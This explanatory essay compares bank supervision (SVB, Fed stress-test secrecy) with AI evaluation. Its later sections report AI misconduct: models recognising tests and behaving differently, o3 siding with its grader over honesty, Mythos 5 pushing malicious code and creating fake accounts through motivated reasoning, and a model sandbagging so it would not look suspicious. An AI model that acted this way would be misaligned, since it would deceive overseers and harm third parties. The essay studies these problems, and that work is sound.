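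After the Riggs case, Congress barred senior examiners from working for a bank they had overseen until a year after leaving the agency. The OCC and the Federal Reserve rotate lead examiners, generally after no more than five years. Rotation weakens personal ties, but a new examiner needs time to understand a bank with hundreds of models, and the bank's information advantage grows in the meantime. Rotation also achieves little if the next person has the same incentives, as Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors shows. In 2010 the Federal Reserve began to move major decisions about the largest banks to a committee that compares those banks with one another. A single bank has a harder time winning over the committee's members, but they depend on what the examiners tell them.

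### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, although its supervisors had already identified many of its weaknesses. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning they had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more.

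According to Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve, published that April, examiners in November 2021 criticised the bank's plans for a sudden loss of deposits. In 2022 they found its board and risk management deficient, lowered its rating, and began drafting an agreement that would require improvements. They were still working on it when the bank failed with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

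The bank had also made its risk look smaller in April 2022 by changing its models to assume that customers would keep their deposits there for longer. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds that lose 5% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. It also has $90 billion of cheap deposits, and the same rise makes them more valuable to the bank by about 1% for each year that customers are expected to stay. If the bank assumes two years, it calculates a loss of $5 billion on the bonds and a gain of $1.8 billion on the deposits, for a net loss of $3.2 billion. If it assumes four years, the net loss falls to $1.4 billion, though its bonds and customers are the same. If the customers leave at once, it loses the full $5 billion.

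The examiners issued a finding about the bank's interest-rate modelling in November 2022, seven months after the change. Barr concluded that supervisors had underestimated the problems and had been too slow to act on those they found, partly because they were expected to gather more evidence and reach a consensus first. He also blamed looser rules and a shift towards lighter supervision under his predecessor. Michelle Bowman, then a fellow governor, objected that the review was one board member's work and called for an independent one. The dates of the findings are not in dispute, however. A supervisory finding carries no fine and no extra capital requirement, so the bank could leave 31 of them open at little immediate cost.

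## Whether to publish the test: the Federal Reserve's stress-test models

Silicon Valley Bank made its interest-rate risk look smaller by changing an assumption in its own model. A bank cannot do that in the annual stress test run by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), because the Fed owns the models. But a bank that knows those models can choose its assets to suit them. The Fed kept the models' details confidential for more than a decade before publishing them in October 2025.

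### From a recession scenario to a capital requirement

The Fed and other US agencies first tested the largest banks in 2009, when investors doubted that many of them could survive. Ten of the 19 institutions tested had to raise a total of $75 billion (Barr, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, 2025). The Fed tested 32 banks in 2026, according to Retail Banker International.

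Each test starts from an imaginary recession. Particle News reports that in the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by about 39%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Fed feeds the scenario and detailed data from each bank into 21 models, which project the bank's revenues and losses over nine quarters. The Fed assumes that the bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so a bank can't improve its result by planning to stop lending. It also tests banks with large trading operations against a sudden market shock.

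The models produce a path for the bank's common equity as a share of its risk-weighted assets (RWA). Since 2020, the Fed has turned the lowest point on that path into a capital requirement:

stress capital buffer = max( 2.5%, starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year's planned dividends ÷ RWA ).

The bank must hold this buffer on top of a 4.5% minimum, and the largest banks also face a surcharge. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of RWA and $60 billion of equity, a ratio of 12%. The Fed projects that the bank would lose $20 billion in the recession, which would lower the ratio to 8%. The bank also plans to pay $2.5 billion in dividends, or 0.5% of RWA. Its buffer is the 4-point fall plus 0.5 points for dividends, or 4.5%, so it needs a ratio of 9%, or $45 billion of equity, before any surcharge. Each $1 billion cut from the projected loss reduces the equity it needs by $1 billion, until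 the buffer reaches its 2.5% floor.

### Leitner and Williams's model

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended keeping the models secret in 2016, warning that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". Banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still fail without warning. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, built a model in which both arguments have some merit.

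A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows ω, the value the risky asset would have in a crisis. The regulator has only an estimate, s, from its own model, and passes a bank that holds the risky asset if s reaches a pass mark. The bank's profit from the risky asset, u(ω), is never negative, so the bank always wants it. Society gains from it only if ω is high enough. A bank that fails the test must switch to the safe asset and bears a cost c, such as a fall in its share price.

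If the regulator reveals s, the bank buys the risky asset whenever it will pass, even if it knows that the estimate is too optimistic. If s is secret, the bank has to judge its chance of passing, p(ω), and buys only if

p(ω) × u(ω) ≥ (1 − p(ω)) × c.

Bad assets are less likely to pass the test, so a bank that fears failing avoids many of them. But if c is high, it also avoids some good ones.

For example, suppose a sound loan is worth 8 to society, an unsound loan costs society 12, and the bank earns 10 from any loan that passes. A strict test passes 80% of sound loans and 30% of unsound ones, while an easier test passes 90% and 45%. The table gives the expected value to society when the bank can make one loan of each kind.

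| | Published | Secret, failing costs the bank 10 | Secret, failing costs the bank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 2.8 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Easier test | 1.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

When the test is published, the bank makes every loan that will pass, including the unsound ones. When the test is secret and failing costs 10, the bank wants at least a 50% chance of passing, so it makes only the sound loan. When failing costs 50, it wants at least an 83% chance, so the strict test deters it from lending at all. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier.

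Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full publication if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. If the pass mark is fixed, publication is better when secrecy would make banks much too cautious. Publication can also be better when banks differ greatly but must all meet the same mark. Suppose one bank is so afraid of failing that no realistic test would reassure it, while another doesn't mind failing. Under a secret strict test, the first makes no loans and the second tries to make both of its possible loans, for a total value of 2.8. Publishing the test gives 2.8 from each bank, for a total of 5.6.

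A regulator could also reveal only the assets that its model rates especially highly. Banks would then buy those assets too freely, but they would infer that the other assets were more likely to fail and would be more careful with them. In the published version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be better than full secrecy if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a capital shortfall costs them little.

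The theory does not settle whether the Fed should publish its models. The Fed applies the same formula to credit card lenders and trading houses, which weakens the case for secrecy, but nobody has shown that banks differ enough to make publishing the better choice. Before 2020, the Fed could block the dividend plans of a bank that did badly on the test. Now it requires the bank to hold a larger capital buffer, so banks probably have less reason to avoid sound loans for fear of a bad result.

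### How banks have responded to the tests

The most direct evidence of gaming comes from Barr, who describes "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s. These contracts would pay out in a recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts were short-term, so a bank would have had to keep renewing them as a real recession approached, when they would have become too expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

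Barr opposes publication, and he gives no names or detailed figures for his example. The example also shows that banks could game the test without seeing the Fed's equations, because they could guess roughly what the next scenario would look like. The results were predictable too. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala reported in 2015 that the losses the Fed projected for individual banks in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those it projected in 2014. A bank could therefore learn a good deal about its next result from its previous one, although part of the correlation must reflect how slowly banks' portfolios change.

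The tests also affected lending. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman (2018) found that tested banks reduced credit, particularly to riskier borrowers. Kristle Cortés and colleagues (2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business lending away from riskier markets, though total lending to small businesses did not fall. A stress test is supposed to discourage some risky lending, so these results could mean either that the tests worked or that they made banks too cautious. To determine which, researchers would need to know whether the loans that banks gave up were sound.

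The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set a precedent for publication when it wrote its stress-test model into a public rule before the financial crisis. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force, although mortgage lending was changing quickly. The test did not show that the companies were in danger before the government took control of both in 2008. It also failed because its scenario for house prices was too mild. A secret model would have missed the same losses if it had also been left unchanged.

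### From the lawsuit to the final rules

Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, objecting that it was setting a binding capital requirement with models and scenarios that the public had no chance to comment on. The Fed announced the same month that it would publish both for comment. Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, complained that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

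Since 2019 the Fed had published some equations and key variables, and illustrations of how its models treated hypothetical loans. In October 2025 it proposed to publish full documentation every year, including equations, coefficients and the reasons for each modelling choice. It released the documentation for the 2026 models at the same time. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, objected that the Fed should first have asked whether disclosure was a good idea, because it could not take the details back.

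In February 2026, the Fed froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first revise the models using public comments. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), calling the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. The June test produced the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital ratio since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). The Federal Reserve (2026) had planned to use largely the same models as in 2025, so this result is not evidence that publication had made the test easier.

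The Fed's board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr voted against. The rules largely follow the proposal, according to Bao's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two results.

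### The case for publication

Bowman argued that banks had no meaningful way to appeal against a capital requirement, and that the requirement changed too much from year to year. A bank can't easily contest a projected loss if it can't see how the Fed calculated it. Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes. If a model projects losses of 8% on loans that would lose 4%, a bank with $20 billion of them may have to hold $800 million too much capital, and may lend less as a result. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec used data from the 2008 crisis to argue that secret and inaccurate models can lead banks to misallocate resources in this way.

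After the vote, the banks' trade groups said that public participation had produced a better test and would help banks plan their capital more carefully. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Bowman attributed two new provisions in the rules to public comments.

The Fed expects the reforms to make capital requirements about 50% less volatile without materially changing their overall level. But averaging two years' results would by itself halve the typical yearly change if each year's result were independent of the last. The Fed could therefore have made buffers much steadier without publishing its models. A drawback of averaging is that a bank whose result worsens from 3% to 5% would at first see its buffer rise only to 4%.

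### The case against publication

Barr expects banks to buy assets whose losses the published models underestimate. If many banks choose the same assets, they may all suffer losses when those assets fail. He also expects banks to invest less in their own risk models and to hold less capital above the minimum once they can predict the requirement. He thinks yearly consultation will make the models slower to change, while banks can create new products at any time.

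His other main objection is that comments will push capital requirements down. A bank that finds a model overestimating its losses has a strong reason to tell the Fed. If the model underestimates its losses on an asset, the bank can keep quiet and buy more of that asset. Independent academics and analysts could report underestimates, and the Fed hopes they will, but they have less reason to spend months studying the models than a bank with billions of dollars at stake. The Fed received only five comments on the 2026 scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, although one comment from a trade group can represent many banks.

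Barr also calculated that the proposed changes to the models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed could have adopted the new models without publishing them, so this objection is to the models themselves. The Fed argued that changes to its revenue model would largely offset the effect. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. In September 2026, the Fed asked for comments on another revision of how it models this income.

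Neither side has good evidence on how much gaming publication will cause. Barr notes that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. Supporters also can't yet show how much more accurate publication will make the models.

### Partial disclosure, several scenarios and chance

The Fed can publish its models but hide the scenario until banks can no longer adjust. It proposed to test banks' balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December, and to publish the draft scenario by 15 October (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Banks would know the equations when they chose their assets, but not the exact recession they would be tested against. This protects the test only if the scenario is hard to predict, and the Fed also proposed to publish more guidance on how it sets the scenario's variables, which could make it easier to predict. A fixed balance-sheet date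 also leaves room for window dressing, which banks already do at the end of a quarter.

Another option is to run several scenarios and count the worst result. The final rules do this for trading, with two market shocks a year instead of one. Suppose a bank would lose $5 billion if interest rates jumped and gain $4 billion if they fell. If the Fed tested only falling rates, the bank would show a gain, but with both shocks the $5 billion loss counts. The bank could still buy protection against just the two published shocks and remain exposed to others. Taking the worse result also tends to raise the requirement for honest banks, unless the Fed makes each shock milder.

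The Fed could also leave part of the test to chance. It already varies the date on which it applies the market shock to banks' trading positions, and in 2025 it proposed widening the range of possible dates from five months to a year. It could go further by publishing two defensible models and choosing one at random after banks' balance sheets are fixed. If one model put losses on office loans two percentage points too low and the other two points too high, a bank would gain nothing on average by buying office loans to exploit the error. But for a bank with $50 billion of such loans, the choice of model would change the projected loss by $2 billion. Banks that sued over unpredictable requirements would be unlikely to accept a swing of that size, although averaging results over several years would reduce it.

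Barr would prefer to stop using the test to set capital requirements. Most banks would have a fixed 2.5% buffer, and the largest trading banks would have a higher requirement linked to their trading risks. The Fed could then run many scenarios and keep its models confidential. He concedes that these requirements would fit individual banks less closely. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called the idea poor policy and inconsistent with the law, according to Banking Dive. If the test did not affect their capital, banks would have much less reason to game it, but also less reason to fix the weaknesses it found unless supervisors made them.

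## What is known about AI systems that model their evaluators

An AI developer facing an outside evaluator is in much the same position as a bank facing the Federal Reserve's stress test. Both know their products better than their evaluators do, have a financial stake in the result, and can prepare. But unlike a bank's loans, an AI system may itself recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

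During an AI system's training, graders, often automated, score its answers, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike an ordinary supervised firm, the system has no shareholders and pays no fines, and its developer may want it to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

### Developers that choose which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their head-to-head comparisons.

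*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that the organisers let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Testing many versions of a model and keeping only the best score raises the rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten identical versions, and luck in the voting gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, the developer gains more, and some of that gain reflects a better model. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Banks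 can pick the most favourable of several risk models in the same way.

Developers with more models on the site also collected more of its users' questions, which they could use for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is evidence of how much a developer could gain from training on the data, but not that any particular developer did so.

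Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had complained that they appeared too rarely. The organisers promised in December 2024 to show models at consistent rates, but the researchers still saw large differences. The researchers recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions.

Developers now also let outsiders assess how dangerous their models are, but keep some control over what the public learns. METR, a non-profit evaluator, could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competing developers. METR was allowed to tell readers that evidence was missing and describe the gaps, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena could not know how many scores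 a developer had withheld.

### How often models notice a test

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether it is being tested, by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), or by examining its internal activity. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

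A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. In one set of simulated tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 correctly identified the tests' purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards, but raised the possibility in only 2% of its chains of thought. A model may also be aware of being graded without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

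Models seem to be growing more aware that they are being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review each transcript of its behavioural audits. In 43% of them, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The results from those 43% of transcripts are therefore in doubt, but it is unclear whether they make the model look better or worse behaved than it is.

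Evaluators can make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced test transcripts that none of the models they tried could reliably tell from real use. They found no confirmed sabotage by four models. But the institute could not rule out that awareness of being tested had affected the behaviour of later models.

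Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also more often mentioned that it was being tested. Models took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased their awareness of being tested and more when the researchers reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not suspect a test.

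### Siding with the grader

A model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between the two by changing what models believed.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. No document described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

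gap = R(grader prefers f, leaders prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, leaders prefer f),

where R is the share of runs in which the model does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If the documents had covered only the grader's preferences, a model might have followed them because it assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. The method is close to a direct test of Lucas's argument, since it changes the rule that the model believes is in force and measures how behaviour changes.

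The researchers applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single training run. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
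| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. It became honest only after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leaders did not.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, of varying strength, across 14 coding evaluations of trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Their preferences among those other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. On short coding tasks, the method also correctly identified which party a model favoured when the researchers had trained it to please that party.

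These results come from a training run without safety training, so they do not show how the version of o3 that OpenAI released would behave. They also cover mainly coding tasks, where training gives models especially clear signals about what earns a high score.

### Fewer attacks, more suspicion of a test

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the clearest example of how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI reported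 no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its chain of thought to see why it held back in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
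|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while the attack rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's attack rate was zero, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because its reasoning suggests that it mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult.

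The newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether they respect the limits set for them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

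Suppose one model attacks in 1% of runs whether or not it suspects a test. Another recognises 98% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks half the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Both will attack in 1% of test runs. In real use, the first would still attack 1% of the time, but the second might attack in up to half of similar situations. Volkswagen's cars posed the same problem in the laboratory.

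If an evaluator looks only at the runs in which the model did not mention a test, few runs may be left. When a model mentions one in 98% of 300 runs, only six remain. Even if it attacked in none of the six, its true attack rate in such runs could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The model might also have been aware of a test in some of those six runs without saying so.

A model's belief that its surroundings are simulated can bias the result in the opposite direction, because attacking an imaginary person seems harmless. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. But models also make this mistake in real work. OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that a model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as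 important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers use such tests to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on METR's behalf that the risk was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods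 would detect a higher risk.

The doubt about the methods matters even though METR agreed with the conclusion. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and Anthropic's methods give a reassuring result for 95% of safe models but also for 80% of dangerous ones. A reassuring result would then lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%.

Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not run their own tests. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that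 the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What the evidence does not show about intent

Investigators can look for a bank's intent in its emails and recorded calls. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its chain of thought, which may leave out whatever determined its behaviour.

Mythos 5 often wrote that the software maintainer was a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this claim when asked, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a proper exercise would never involve a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 made such errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

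The researchers also replayed the incident in a simulation and inserted as many as 16 clarifications into the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of these runs, although when they asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

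If a bank manager acted this way, a court might well infer that he knew what he was doing. That inference is less secure for a model, because training may have taught it to answer questions about harm correctly without teaching it to apply those answers during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test this. In its original incident report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

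Some mistaken beliefs arise more simply, because the model was given false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet.

The o3 results also leave the motive open. Højmark and colleagues measured whether a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. It could depend on them because the model valued approval for its own sake or because approval served some other goal. Training can also favour behaviour that pleases graders without the model planning it, much as competition for loans can favour banks whose models happen to underestimate risk.

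The strongest sign of deliberate concealment in this research is a single case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite. A model had obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This suggests the model tried to avoid detection on one task, but is not evidence that it had a lasting goal of deceiving its developer.

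## Which supervisory methods carry over to AI

A supervisor can limit what a bank gains by understating its risk without knowing why the bank did it, and unclear motives need not prevent oversight of an AI system either. AI oversight involves both the developer and the model. The developer is a firm with money to lose and employees who may disclose what they know, so methods that worked on banks could work on it. The model has no money or employees and responds only to its training and surroundings. The comparisons below are inferences from the record on banks, carmakers and insurers, except where they are attributed to a named author or company, and most have little direct evidence from AI to support them.

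### Limits that do not depend on test results

A leverage ratio applies to a bank however safe its own risk models make it look. The closest AI counterpart is a limit on what a model can reach, such as blocking its internet access, which the model cannot loosen by behaving well in a test. Under a related rule, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

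These limits have familiar weaknesses. A developer with a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model below the threshold. Isolation makes a model less useful, and it fails if engineers set it up wrongly. A configuration error, for example, let Claude models reach real systems.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes limits that tighten with risk, modelled on the Basel rules. They would apply to the AI systems that developers use internally. Each system gets a score for the damage it could do:

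effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R,

where C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency, A is the system's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A system with C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 40. If the developer takes away half its autonomy, it scores 20. A higher score brings stricter isolation, slower deployment and more independent audits. A completely isolated system would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum R for the most capable ones.

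Mehta compares the score to risk-weighted assets, and developers could game it in much the same way. A developer knows more than anyone else about its system's autonomy and reach, and it saves money by underreporting either one. The score also measures both factors relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous with the same training compute, no score would change.

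The comparison with bank capital breaks down because capital absorbs losses, whereas Mehta's buffers consist of testing, time and audits, which may prevent an accident but cannot cover the losses from one. The proposal also assumes that developers would report candidly to a scheme that starts as a voluntary pilot. Neither of the two US agencies Mehta suggests to run it can currently require them to do so.

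### Common tasks and held-back tests

Bank supervisors find outliers by giving every bank the same hypothetical portfolio. Evaluators can easily do the same with AI models, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it ran eight models through the same hacking challenges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applied the idea to whole companies. METR assessed whether AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without anyone's knowledge or approval. It considered what harm the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, rather than each time a company releases a product.

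Results can be compared only if the models are tested under similar conditions. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if it has better software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Comparing models, like comparing banks, also cannot reveal a fault that they all share, and such faults are likely because developers train on similar data with similar methods.

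Evaluators can also copy a model and run it through the same situation thousands of times, which bank supervisors cannot do with a bank. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 of 10,000 runs that contain a hint of a test, and in 150 of 10,000 runs without the hint. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 tries, so the hint almost certainly matters. Evaluators can also read some of a model's internal activity, which may show that it suspects a test even when its answers do not. But repetition reduces only random error, and a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it in every copy.

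The Federal Reserve and the banks have disputed whether it should publish its stress test. The same question arises for AI tests, and the case for secrecy is stronger there. A bank has to rearrange its business to exploit a test it knows, while a developer can train a model directly on the test. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 15 of them. If the developer discards those 15, then 5 of the remaining 85 models are dangerous, or 6%. Suppose the developer instead retrains the 15 until they pass, which fixes ten but only teaches the other five to pass. Then 10 of the 100 models are dangerous, including the five the test missed. All 100 now pass, so the result no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones.

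A developer could avoid training its models on the test answers by using one set of tests to improve them and another, seen only by an outside evaluator, for the final evaluation. A model could still recognise that it is being tested, just as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests from a few general features.

### Records of real use

European regulators began testing car emissions on the road because laboratory results had misled them. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of what models do in ordinary work. Even if a model wrongly suspects that real work is a test, the record shows how it behaves under that suspicion.

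Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders should do more than test the finished model shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the developer uses the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

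Records work best for frequent misconduct. If a reliable monitor finds no serious violations in a million tasks, the true rate is probably below three per million. At that rate, 100 million tasks a year could still include up to 300 violations, or up to 600 if the monitor misses half of them. A developer can use such records to show that minor violations are rare, but it would need far more data to rule out a violation that would be catastrophic even once.

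*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) separates everyday supervision from the prevention of financial crises. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to help regulators with the everyday work, because data are plentiful, the rules are fairly stable and mistakes do little harm. Any method that learns from data is poorly suited to crises, because a typical OECD country has one only about every 43 years and each differs from the last.

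### Penalties and licences

Fines can deter developers. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine affects a model's behaviour only if the developer responds by retraining or restricting the model. Training can discourage misconduct that a grader catches, but it does not correct misconduct the grader misses, and it may favour versions of the model whose misconduct is harder to detect.

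*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies how a regulator could use only evidence from models' outputs to get providers of bad models to stay out of the market voluntarily. Suppose a provider pays €1 million to enter, and earns €10 million if its model passes a test but nothing if it fails. A provider whose model has a 5% chance of passing expects to earn €0.5 million, less than the entry payment, so it stays out. One whose model has an 80% chance expects to earn €8 million, so it enters. As in Colliard's scheme for banks, the regulator does not need to know which providers have the bad models.

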